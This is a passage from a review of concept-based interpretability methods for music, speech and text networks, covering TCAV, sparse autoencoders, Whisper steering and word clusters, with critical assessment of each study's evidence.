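The linear classifiers separated concept excerpts from random ones with an accuracy above 0.9 for every concept, and the accuracy was usually 1. Foscarin and colleagues conclude that each CAV represents its concept, but high accuracy alone doesn't show this. In a space of m dimensions, a flat boundary can split m + 1 points into any two groups, except in special arrangements such as three points on a line. The last block of a standard ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers for each position in its input. A classifier could therefore perfectly separate 30 concept excerpts from several hundred random ones even if someone had assigned them to the two groups at random.

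The accuracy is informative only if it is measured on excerpts that the classifier didn't train on. The default classifier in Captum, the software library that Foscarin and colleagues used, sets aside a third of the examples for testing. The sample code for custom classifiers in the library's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, does the same. But Foscarin and colleagues used a support vector machine instead, and don't say whether they kept the split.

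Even a perfect score on new excerpts would show only that the concept examples have something in common. Foscarin and colleagues point out that the Alberti excerpts all have quite simple harmony. A direction for simple harmony would explain the negative results for Debussy and Scriabin at least as well as a direction for the Alberti bass. A single pianist also played all the Alberti excerpts, whereas the random ones come from MAESTRO, so the CAV may reflect that pianist's touch or style. A better comparison set would contain the same pieces played by the same pianist, but with the left-hand chords struck together.

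The counterpoint examples are harder to defend because they are all by Bach. A network trained to recognise composers probably has similar activations for most of Bach's music by its penultimate layer, whatever the texture. The concept classifier could then separate the fugues from the random excerpts by a direction that represents Bach rather than counterpoint, and a step in that direction would raise the score for Bach. Fugues by other composers would make a fairer test. The positive result for Mozart suggests that the direction represents something more, but the network may just confuse the two composers.

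The choice of layer adds a further problem. In a standard ResNet-50, only averaging and a linear layer follow the last block. If Foscarin and colleagues used this block, the gradient of a composer's score is the same for every excerpt, and so is its product with the CAV. Each run then gives a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 for any set of pieces, and ten such runs pass the threshold only if at least nine give the same score. The positive result for Bach would mean that a step towards "Alberti bass" raises the Bach score for any music, and would contain no information about Bach's own pieces.

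Foscarin and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the negative results, since a composer's pieces may contain a concept that the classifier doesn't rely on. They also say there is no proof that the network understands the concepts as a listener would.

### Patterns found in the activations

Foscarin and colleagues also tried concept discovery. They used factorisation rather than clustering because an excerpt can contain an Alberti bass and a smooth melody at the same time, sometimes in the same notes.

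The activations of many excerpts form a table with four dimensions: excerpt n, pitch h, time w and filter c. Non-negative Tucker decomposition approximates this table by

A(n, h, w, c) ≈ Σ t(i, j, k, l) · P(n, i) · H(h, j) · W(w, k) · E(c, l)

where the sum runs over i, j, k and l, and every entry is zero or more. P, H, W and E are four small tables, one per dimension, and t gives the weight of each combination of their columns. Each column of E is a direction in the space of filter activations and serves as a concept. The simpler factorisation used for images would put all excerpts, pitches and times into one long list of rows. The Tucker version compressed the activations up to 15 times more with the same effect on predictions, but it took much longer to compute.

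The network is convolutional, so the method can also mark where in the piano roll a concept is present. The user can see and listen to the five excerpts where the concept is strongest and the five where it is weakest. A slider sets how strong the concept must be for the display to highlight it.

Foscarin and colleagues mostly compared two composers at a time, because people find it easier to understand why the network chose one composer over another than why it chose one at all. They replaced the network's activations with an approximation built from the concepts and checked whether the predictions changed. Three to five concepts were enough to reach the maximum agreement with the original predictions. This is a modest result, because a choice between two composers depends only on the difference between two scores.

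One concept counted towards Chopin and against Bach. Foscarin and colleagues describe it as fast upward or downward movements in the upper register, in parallel or broken thirds, sixths or octaves. This is a real musical pattern that few people would have thought to test. But the display also highlighted four small, apparently unrelated patches in the low notes, so the direction may mix two concepts. Other concepts had no obvious musical name. All concepts had to fit into 20 seconds, so none could capture the structure of a whole piece.

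Only the researchers judged these concepts. *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition* (Szojak and Praher, 2025) later tested a similar method on listeners, using a network that sorts recordings into four groups of emotions. Thirteen people who had learned an instrument heard sets of four clips, three in which a concept was strongest and one in which it was weakest. They picked the odd one out 76% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 31% to 100%. Their descriptions of the concept that everyone got right centred on genre, while their descriptions of the hardest one had no common theme. The task was fairly easy, because the odd clip came from the opposite extreme of the same concept rather than from another concept.

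### Taking the sound itself apart

A listener who hears a whole excerpt still has to work out which part matters. In *Listen to Interpret*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) wanted to isolate that part and play it. If a network detects an alarm in a house where a dog is barking and a baby is crying, the explanation should be the sound of the alarm alone.

Parekh and colleagues factorise the input sound instead of the activations. They approximate its spectrogram as the product of two matrices, W and H, with no negative entries. Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies, and each row of H gives the loudness of one pattern over time. They first learn W from the training recordings and then keep it fixed. A second network, the interpreter, receives activations from three layers of the classifier and outputs H. They train it mainly to make WH reproduce the spectrogram and to make a linear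 layer, applied to a summary of H, reproduce the classifier's answer. The weights of that linear layer show which patterns count towards the answer, and the method turns those patterns back into sound.

One test used ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 environmental sounds. The interpreter gave the same answer as the classifier for only 65.7% of the clips, or 73.3% in another version. For the rest, the explanation comes from a model whose answer differs from that of the network it is meant to explain. Parekh and colleagues also removed the relevant patterns from each clip and ran the classifier again. When they removed the largest selection of patterns, the probability of the original class fell by a median of 0.113, compared with less than 0.0001 for an equal number of random patterns. The classifier evidently responds to the selected sounds, but it usually keeps most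 of its confidence without them. The random comparison is weak, since many of the 100 patterns may be nearly silent in any one clip.

In a test with street noise from New York, fifteen people rated how well the extracted sounds matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. They preferred Parekh and colleagues' method to an earlier one for music, dogs and alert signals, but preferred the earlier one for machinery impacts. For the other classes, they had no clear preference.

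These explanations suit a classifier of alarms and dogs better than a classifier of composers. An alarm can be separated from a bark by its frequencies. But an Alberti bass and a struck chord on the same piano have the same frequencies and differ only in when the notes sound, and counterpoint is a relation between melodies. Foscarin and colleagues similarly argue that the reason for a decision can't always be extracted directly from the input. Their method can use whatever the network has computed from the notes, but the listener has to find the pattern in the excerpt.

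### Singers' voices and genres

In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) studied recorded songs instead of composers' piano rolls, and asked whether music networks associate genres with the singer's gender or language. For example, a network trained mostly on male metal singers might treat a male voice as a sign of metal.

Gebhardt and colleagues studied four networks that turn a recording into a vector for use in other programs. MERT and MuQ were trained on music without human labels, MuQ-MuLan is a version of MuQ also trained to match music with text, and Whisper is a speech recogniser. The songs were 22,168 half-minute previews from a dataset of singers, plus 251 tracks chosen to fill gaps. The concepts were female voice, male voice and seven languages. Within every genre, they took equal numbers of tracks with and without the concept, so that a CAV for "female" wouldn't simply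 point towards pop. They trained 500 CAVs per concept, each on a random quarter of the data.

These networks don't output a genre, so there is no class score to take the gradient of. Gebhardt and colleagues instead define their score as the share of a genre's tracks that fall on the concept's side of the boundary. Half the tracks in each genre have the concept, so they expect a score of 0.5 if the network treats genre and concept separately.

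MERT's scores for "female" were well below 0.5 in metal, rock and hip-hop and above 0.5 in electronic music, R&B and soul. Classical music had MERT's second-lowest score but scored above 0.5 in the other three networks. MuQ-MuLan had much more extreme scores than MuQ, and Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that learning from text strengthened MuQ-MuLan's cultural associations. For Portuguese, Whisper's scores were close to 0.5 in most genres, while MERT had high scores for Brazilian and Latin American music and, surprisingly, its highest for hip-hop.

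The score depends heavily on how well the CAV works, however. If the CAV classifies a share h of the female singers in a genre as female, and a share f of the male singers, then

score = (h + f) / 2

If h is 0.6 and f is 0.1 for metal, the score is 0.35, because the CAV mistakes many women for men and few men for women. A CAV that makes no mistakes has h = 1 and f = 0, which gives 0.5 in every genre. In any genre, the score differs from 0.5 by at most the CAV's error rate for that genre.

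This puts two of the comparisons in doubt. Whisper's CAVs for Portuguese were almost perfect, so its scores had to be near 0.5. The average accuracy for "female" exceeded 80% in every network except MuQ-MuLan, which had the most extreme scores. Lower accuracy leaves room for such scores, though Gebhardt and colleagues find it notable that they were so strong despite it. The direction of the mistakes is still informative, because if a CAV from balanced data misclassifies women in metal as men, the vectors for metal probably lie on the male side. But the score can't show that a program using these vectors would rely on gender to recognise metal.

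Gebhardt and colleagues came closer to testing this with a CAV for hip-hop. When they used it to rank hip-hop tracks in MuQ-MuLan, men were overrepresented in the top half, although the test set contained as many women. They then mixed the CAV with the one for "female":

new direction = (1 − λ) · hip-hop + λ · female

The share of men in the top half fell almost steadily as λ increased. This was to be expected, since at λ = 1 the ranking uses only the female direction. Some of the tracks labelled as by men that stayed near the top actually had female singers, which suggests that the CAV does respond to the voice. The paper doesn't report how well the mixed direction still distinguishes hip-hop from other genres, which determines whether the correction is useful.

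### Generated clips as concept examples

Both studies of chosen concepts depended on examples that took a lot of work to collect. *ConceptCaps* (Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski, 2026) provides a ready-made set of 21,433 generated 30-second clips, labelled with attributes from a list of 200 that covers instruments, genres, moods and tempo.

A small network was trained on 1,890 clearly labelled clips from MusicCaps, a collection of 5,521 music clips that people had described in words. It learned which attributes tend to occur together, so the new combinations it produced avoid contradictions such as "quiet death metal". A language model turned each combination into a description, and the music generator MusicGen turned the description into sound.

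To test the dataset, Sienkiewicz and colleagues used its clips as concept examples for a genre classifier trained on real recordings. The TCAV score for "acoustic guitar" was about 0.9 for country, and the score for "slow tempo" was about 0.8 for classical music and low for metal. They conclude that the classifier has learned sensible concepts and that the dataset works. But the "acoustic guitar" score could also be high because those clips sound like country music in other ways. They report no significance test and no comparison with concept examples taken from real recordings.

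This problem is likely because of the step that makes the combinations plausible. If acoustic guitars mostly accompany folk and country songs in MusicCaps, the generated clips will preserve that association, and a CAV for the guitar may also capture other features of those styles. Concept examples should ideally break such associations, as Gebhardt and colleagues did by balancing genres. Researchers can select a balanced subset from thousands of labelled clips if those clips include the unusual combinations. Sienkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering may exclude experimental and cross-cultural music, and that MusicGen favours Western styles.

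The labels describe what MusicGen was asked to produce, which may differ from what it produced. Most clearly, some clips labelled as singing contain no audible singing. A CAV trained on those clips would be named after a sound they don't contain. Another network rated how well the clips matched their descriptions, but Sienkiewicz and colleagues note that such ratings don't always agree with human judgement. They leave checks by listeners to future work.

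Generated clips may also differ from real recordings in ways that affect the classifier. Sienkiewicz and colleagues took both the concept examples and the comparison inputs from the same generator, which prevents the CAV from separating artificial music from real music. A CAV trained on recordings of real guitars could still point in a different direction. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy (2023) found that explanations of image networks changed greatly with the choice of example dataset, so researchers need to test whether generated and recorded examples give similar explanations.

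Generation's greatest potential advantage is that it could produce the same piece with and without a concept. The Alberti experiment lacked such pairs. Separate prompts can't produce them, because even a small change in wording gives an entirely different piece. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) instead steers a few layers of the generator to change attributes such as tempo or an instrument, which preserves more of the original music. Pairs made this way could be good concept examples if listeners confirmed that only the intended attribute had changed.

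## Sounds and phonemes in speech recognition networks

Linguists named the basic concepts of speech long ago. A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the b in "bat" and the p in "pat", and English has about 40 of them. A program called a forced aligner can use a recording and its text to mark where each phoneme begins and ends. Speech network researchers therefore have thousands of labelled examples, whereas Foscarin and colleagues needed a pianist to compose 30 for the Alberti bass.

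Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concepts in two speech transformers, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper has an encoder that processes speech and a decoder that produces the text, and was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings in many languages. HuBERT has only an encoder, which was trained on English speech to predict labels for hidden stretches of sound. Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers in both Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using just under 2,800 hours of audio (about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds). Each layer outputs 768 numbers for every frame, which lasts a fiftieth of a second. The SAE represents these numbers using a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which 50 on average are active in each frame.

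### From a feature to a name

To find phoneme features, Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 recordings of read speech with their texts. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme occupied more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. On 1,000 test recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy at the last layer was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

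This criterion is lenient because one correct label is enough, however many others are wrong. If the active features in a frame had ten different labels between them, one would match by chance about a quarter of the time. Aparin and colleagues don't report how often random labels would succeed. Their results suggest that most phonemes have their own features, but not that someone could identify the phoneme from the active features.

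For sounds such as laughter, Aparin and colleagues used recordings that already had labels. They tried each feature as a detector at many thresholds and accepted it if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. This score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with a score of 0.6, which could mean that four in ten detections were wrong and four in ten cases were missed. That score was the best result from thousands of features and many thresholds, and the researchers describe no test of the selected features on further recordings. Both networks had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, but none that reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

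Aparin and colleagues identified some concepts by averaging the spectrograms of one-second windows around the moments when a feature was active. For two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer, most of the energy lay on one side of the centre. One is active when speech begins and the other when it ends. These concepts are temporal because a single instant of sound can't show whether someone has just started speaking.

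The automatic method needs no labels. It extracts the frames in which a feature exceeds a threshold, joins them and divides the result into two-second pieces. An audio captioning model describes each piece, and the language model GPT-4o mini merges the captions into one description. The method produced names that were missing from the datasets' labels, such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing". But it gave the name "a man is speaking" to a feature that was active on the syllable "ba".

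The captioning model had learned mainly from music and environmental sounds, so its training rarely required it to distinguish one syllable from another. Joining the frames makes the task harder. If each "ba" lasts a fifth of a second, a two-second piece contains ten of them, possibly from ten people and without the words around them. Aparin and colleagues observed that the captioning model could mistake repeated vowels from different speakers for a conversation. The test recordings were also mostly speech, so weak but frequent activations could lead to a speech-related name for a music feature.

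A useful name for a feature should predict both when the feature is active and when it isn't. "A man is speaking" is a poor name for a feature that responds to "ba" in a man's voice, because it is also true of most other syllables he says. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested automatically generated names on examples that hadn't been used to produce them. The score was the AUROC, the probability that an example with the feature is ranked above one without it when the ranking is based on the name. Guessing would score 0.5. Names for text features scored 0.921, names for audio features 0.653, and names for features that respond to both 0.558. The names for audio features were therefore better than guessing, but much less predictive than those for text features.

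Some methods avoid free captions. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes linear maps from SAE features to pitch, loudness and a measure of timbre, all of which a program can compute from the recording. Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, use words, but only from a fixed list. They start from CLAP, a network that represents sounds and texts as vectors in a shared space, and approximate a sound's vector as a weighted sum of 35 to 45 word vectors. The words come from the 2,000 most frequent tags in a collection of sound recordings. Classification accuracy hardly changed. On environmental sounds, it was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for the original vectors. However, the method describes whole clips rather than features, and everyday sound tags would hardly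 help describe a speech sound such as "ba".

### Testing the names of neurons

Captions had already been used to name neurons, the single activations of a network. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) presented the first automatic method for doing this in sound classifiers. A captioning model describes every clip in a collection, and a language model summarises what the captions of the clips that most activate a neuron have in common. The method then deletes any point that also applies to the least activating clips. Another version compares the captions with a fixed list of names and chooses the name whose match to the captions best tracks the neuron's activation across clips.

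Wu and colleagues first tested their method on output neurons, whose correct names are known because each neuron stands for one class. With the fixed list, they correctly named all 50 output neurons of their most accurate classifier, a transformer called AST, and 76% and 58% of those in two versions of another classifier. This is an easy test, since each output neuron is trained to separate its class from the others and the list contains the class names.

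Neurons in the middle layers have no known correct names. Wu and colleagues found the descriptions from online workers unsatisfactory, so they rated the names of 120 neurons themselves. The summaries scored 3.49 out of 5 and the names from the fixed list scored 3.24. The raters had designed the method. They also judged each name on the clips that activated the neuron most, so the ratings can't show whether the names predict anything about other clips.

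In a harder test, Wu and colleagues removed all neurons whose summary mentioned a given class, about 2,800 per class on average in AST. This lowered that class's score by 10.7 and the other classes' scores by 6.8. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both by about 13.5, so the summaries select neurons with a more specific effect. Naming neurons from the fixed list had been perfect on the output layer, but it found no class-specific neurons in the middle of the same network, where removing the neurons named for a class lowered that class's score by 7.2 and the others by 7.4.

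In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) replaced captions with logical expressions. They computed 57 acoustic measures for each three-second music clip and turned some of them into tags. For example, a clip in the top quarter for average frequency is "bright", and one in the bottom quarter for energy is "soft". A program then searched for a combination of tags, such as "bright and not rich", that matched the clips that strongly activated a neuron but not those that barely activated it.

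They applied this to the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of two small classifiers, one for genres and one for instruments. A name counted as confirmed if the neuron activated strongly for at least half of the new pieces that fitted the name. Nine names were confirmed in the genre classifier and ten in the instrument classifier. A statistical comparison with pieces that didn't fit the name supported seven of the nine and nine of the ten.

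These numbers come from ten pieces per neuron, so five hits were enough for confirmation. One neuron was confirmed with seven hits for "crisp and smooth", but in the statistical comparison its activations were hardly higher for matching pieces than for others (p = 0.56). Das and Hitzler used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each test. Dividing that threshold by the number of tests, as Foscarin and colleagues did for their composers, leaves four genre names and three instrument names.

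Their classifiers also receive the same 57 measures used to make the tags, so a neuron's name describes the input values that activate it. Those values are much easier to find than a concept that a network has built from raw sound. Each measure summarises three seconds, so the names can't describe the order of events.

### Whether the same features return

SAE training starts from random values, and a feature that appears in only one training run would be a poor candidate for a concept. Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same HuBERT activations from different starting values. They counted a feature as recovered if the other SAE had a feature that overlapped with it enough, meaning that the frames in which both were active made up more than half of those in which at least one was. The table gives the share of the 6,144 features that were recovered.

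| Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Other sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

Aparin and colleagues report that more than 50% of features are consistent, but that holds only for the late layers, and mostly for speech. The laughter and whispering features came largely from early layers, where few features reappeared. The percentages may somewhat understate the stability, because features that are never active in the test recordings can't match anything.

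HuBERT and Whisper features hardly overlapped. On speech, between 50 and 180 features matched, at most 3%. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The networks may still hold similar information but divide it differently among their features. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for a vowel, active in 100 frames, and the other has three that cover 40, 30 and 30 of those frames, depending on the neighbouring consonants. The best overlap is 40%, so no features match, although both SAEs mark the same vowel. The two networks' similar phoneme accuracies fit this explanation.

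### Erasing a vowel

If the features separate phonemes well, it should be possible to remove one vowel and keep the others. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well they distinguish "A" from other letters, then removed them in that order, repeatedly retraining a linear classifier on the rest. Once they had removed 1,152 features, about 19% of the total, the classifier could hardly recognise "A". It still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%.

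The separation is real but incomplete, with a margin of about 500 features. The choice of sounds may partly explain why it is incomplete. In English, the names of the letters A, I and O each glide from one vowel to another, and A and I end in a similar sound. A feature for that ending would help with both letters.

Erasing a concept requires removing many more features than are needed to recognise it. One or two of the best features were enough to tell a vowel from the others, but if 300 features each allow a classifier to recognise "A", all 300 must be removed to erase that information. Erasing accent information required removing about 2,000 features. Aparin and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on text, where removing tens of features was enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation. They attribute the difference to the greater redundancy of speech features and to the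 way a property such as accent is spread over individual sounds, rhythm and intonation.

Both reasons are plausible, but the number also depends on the classifier. The 19% figure comes from a classifier that could give features arbitrarily large weights and so exploit very faint traces. When Aparin and colleagues used a standard classifier that penalises large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. They distrust this result because the penalty may hide information that is still there, but they concede that the unpenalised classifier was unstable, since it had more features than training examples. The contrast with text would be firmer if someone had applied the same classifier to both. The experiment removes features only from the classifier's input, so it shows where information about a vowel is stored, not how HuBERT uses it.

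A study of audio codecs supports the second reason for some networks. Codecs compress sound into short codes from which a decoder can rebuild it. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on four codecs and used the features to distinguish American from British accents. With the fewest active features, a version of EnCodec lost between 16 and 20 points of F1 score relative to its original activations, while the other three codecs lost less than 10. So how widely accent is spread varies between networks. Aparin and colleagues had left EnCodec out of their analysis because they couldn't obtain a sufficiently sparse SAE for it.

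### Steering Whisper

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking, a fault known as hallucination. Aparin and colleagues used this fault to test whether SAE features affect a network's output. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech. They counted a false detection when that estimate was below 0.5 for a recording without speech.

They trained a linear classifier to predict false detections from the SAE features and selected the 100 features with the largest weights β, positive or negative. While Whisper ran, they replaced its activations with

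D(z + αs) + d, where sⱼ = −sign(βⱼ) for the selected features and 0 for all others

Here z is the list of feature values, D and d belong to the SAE's decoder, and α sets the steering strength. For example, steering with α = 1 would lower a feature that favours hallucination from 2.4 to 1.4 and raise an inactive feature that counts against hallucination from 0 to 1.

The table gives the share of false detections on three collections of recordings without speech, and the word error rate on clearly read English. The third row gives the results of a simpler method that shifts the activations by the average difference between clips with and without false detections.

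| Change to Whisper | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM! | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 5.1% |
| SAE inserted, no steering | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.2% |
| Average difference | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| 100 features, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 5.5% |
| 10 features, α = 3 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.4% |
| 100 features, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98.4% |

Steering 100 features with α = 1 reduces the average false detection rate by 70%, from 0.37 to 0.11, and raises word errors only slightly. About a quarter of the improvement comes from inserting the SAE, which reproduces the activations imperfectly even without steering. At α = 3, Whisper no longer produces false detections, but it can't transcribe speech either. Only about 50 features are normally active in a frame, so changing 100 features by 3 probably overwhelms the rest. Steering ten features at this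 strength does little harm, but it is clearly better than the average difference only on WHAM!, where inserting the SAE already helps.

Four of the same researchers then studied the problem in more detail in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). They kept 26,963 clips for the final test and added the much larger Whisper large-v3. They also used a stricter measure, which counts a hallucination if either the no-speech probability is too low or Whisper's confidence in its words is too high, so the hallucination rates are much higher than before. They scaled each change to the feature's usual size, and changing 10 to 25 features was enough.

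| Model and steering | Hallucinations | Word errors, clear English | Word errors, harder English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 22.0% |
| Small, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 79.0% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Large-v3, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Large-v3, two layers | 27.3% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 59.9% |

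The headline result for the large model, 27.3%, comes from steering two layers. Steering only the last layer gives almost the same reduction with far fewer errors. Chinese recognition gets much worse in every case. Aparin and colleagues point out that the SAE was not trained on Chinese speech, and inserting it without steering already raised the error rate from 22.0% to 30.4% in the small model, averaged over the layers. But steering seems to cause much of the damage, so the selected features probably do more than signal hallucination.

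They also compared their method with Calm-Whisper, which retrains a few attention heads in the decoder. On a collection of city sounds, Calm-Whisper reduced hallucinations in the large model from 96.0% to 15.5%, compared with 30.7% for steering the last layer and 19.9% for steering two layers. It also caused fewer word errors than either form of steering. Steering has the advantage of not changing the network's weights.

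Both experiments show that SAE features influence Whisper's output, which the phoneme and vowel tests couldn't show. But the researchers selected these features by their weights in a classifier, which doesn't require knowing what the features respond to. The named features come from different experiments than the ones shown to affect the output.

### Emotion from words and tone of voice

A concept bottleneck removes this gap. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (Zhang and Hain, 2026) presents one that recognises a speaker's emotion. Separate programs transcribe the speech, measure pitch, volume and speaking rate, and estimate the speaker's age and sex. The measurements are converted into words, such as "very low" or "fast", and a language model predicts the emotion from this description alone. None of the programs was trained on emotion labels, and each acoustic measure has only five levels,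 so the description can carry far less hidden information than the concept scores in the video bottlenecks.

Before fine-tuning, the language models relied too heavily on the transcript. In the CREMA-D dataset, actors speak the same twelve neutral sentences in six emotions, so the words don't indicate the emotion. Given only the acoustic descriptions, Qwen2.5 reached an average F1 score of 27.9 out of 100 across the emotions. Adding the transcript lowered the score to 5.9 because the model labelled almost everything neutral. Fine-tuning on labelled examples corrected this, and adding the transcript then raised the score slightly, from 43.0 to 44.2.

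Zhang and Hain also removed single concepts from the input of the fine-tuned models. Without the speaking rate, 48% of the "neutral" predictions on CREMA-D changed to "disgust", all for fast speech. In this dataset, neutral sentences tend to be fast and disgusted ones slow, so the models had learned a pattern that may be peculiar to these actors. On MELD, a dataset of television dialogue, removing the volume level changed 7% of the "happy" predictions to "neutral", although the overall score barely changed. Some of these changes may have occurred because the models were never trained on descriptions with a missing line.

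The table compares the best combination of concepts with a version of the model that takes the recording as input, both after fine-tuning. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations.

| Dataset | Concepts | Direct audio |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 45.6 | 78.7 |
| IEMOCAP | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| MELD | 38.5 | 41.1 |

Direct audio does better everywhere, and the gain is by far the largest where only the voice conveys the emotion. Fine-tuning on audio also adjusted the part of the model that processes sound, so the information missing from the concepts may not explain the whole difference. But the concepts clearly leave out a lot. For example, they include only the average and spread of pitch over the whole utterance, so a voice that rises steadily gets the same description as one that falls.

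## Words and topics in text transformers

Text is already divided into words when it reaches a network, so it doesn't have to be segmented as an image does, and a heatmap over a film review marks words that anyone can read. But a single word often explains little. In "the film is a hot mess", "hot" has nothing to do with temperature, and in "not very good" the judgement lies in the whole phrase. *SelfExplain* (2021), a text classifier that explains its own answers, therefore takes its concepts from a syntax tree, which shows how the words in a sentence group into phrases. A topic such as politics extends over a whole passage and may never be named in it.

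Transformers give the same word a different activation in each context. The vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. Word activations can therefore show how a network handles meaning, but searching for a word isn't enough to collect examples of a concept.

### Which token to use

A transformer outputs one vector for every token, so anyone looking for a concept in a text has to choose a token or combine several. The choice depends partly on the network. In BERT, a widely used text network from 2018, attention runs in both directions, so the vector for a word can contain information from the entire sentence. In language models that generate text, each token receives information only from earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". Both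 begin with the same two words, so the activations at "bar" are the same in every layer, and a method that uses only that token cannot distinguish the pub from the piece of metal.

One solution is to use the last token's vector, which can draw on everything before it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token for this reason. BERT instead has a special marker at the start of every input, and classifiers commonly use the marker's vector as a summary of the text. Either vector may show that a concept is present, but finding which words it came from requires a second method.

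The alternative is to measure the concept at every token and combine the results. Suppose a feature responds to Europe, and there are two 20-token posts, neither of which mentions Europe at the end. The first is about applying for a PhD and mentions Europe once, while the second is about Europe.

| | Post about a PhD | Post about Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens | one, with a value of 6 | five, with a value of 4 each |
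| Maximum | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Share of active tokens | 5% | 25% |
| Last token, if the feature is inactive there | 0 | 0 |

The maximum ranks the PhD post first, while the mean and the share of active tokens favour the post about Europe. The maximum therefore suits a concept that a single word can express, and the other two suit a topic. Published comparisons aren't always clear about which measure they use. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum in its description of the method and the mean in its results.

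### Clusters of words in seven networks

An early attempt to find concepts in text networks avoided the problem by studying single words. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) presented ConceptX, a method that clusters the activations of words in context and compares the clusters with categories linguists already use. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles, discarded rare words and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word. This left about 25,000 different words in ten contexts each. For each layer of seven 12-layer networks, they grouped the activations into 1,000 clusters.

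The human categories ranged from spelling to meaning. They included word endings and other letter sequences, capitalisation, parts of speech, the grammatical role of a word in its phrase, and two collections of words grouped by meaning: WordNet, a lexical database, and LIWC, a word list from psychology. A cluster received the name of a category if

(words in both the cluster and the category) / (words in the cluster) ≥ 0.9

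A cluster of 20 words counts as an adverb cluster if at least 18 of them are adverbs. The formula in the paper divides by the size of the category instead of the size of the cluster. A noun cluster would then have to contain 90% of all the nouns in the data, which is hardly possible when clusters average 250 occurrences. The results only make sense if the division is by cluster size.

| Network | Clusters with a match | Clusters left unnamed |
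|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| BERT, with capitals | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| BERT, without capitals | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4% | 27.6% |

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that networks trained on many languages learn more linguistic properties. Part of the difference has a simpler cause, which is that multilingual networks split words into smaller pieces and many of their clusters just contain words that share a letter sequence. These sequences, which often have no meaning, matched up to 48% of clusters. But multilingual BERT also had more clusters for parts of speech than the uncased English BERT, so the suggestion may still be partly right.

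The lower layers mostly grouped words by letter sequences, endings and dictionary meaning. Clusters for parts of speech and grammatical roles were more common in higher layers, especially layers 8 to 10. This order is plausible because a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each token and adds context layer by layer. A word list such as WordNet ignores context, but telling whether "run" is a noun or a verb requires seeing the sentence. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, changed much less from layer to layer.

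Capitalisation was an exception, a spelling feature whose clusters followed the same pattern as grammar. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of these clusters consisted of names of people, places and the like. The network had probably grouped the words as names, which are usually capitalised. A cluster can therefore be given the wrong label even with a 90% match.

Many of the unnamed clusters combined categories. One contained countries and the adjectives derived from them, and another contained several forms of verbs with related meanings. Sajjad and colleagues report that combinations of three categories can explain most of the unnamed clusters. But a combination is easier to match than a single category. Nouns, verbs and adjectives together cover most of the vocabulary, so matching that combination can reveal almost nothing about a cluster.

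### Concepts whose removal changes the prediction

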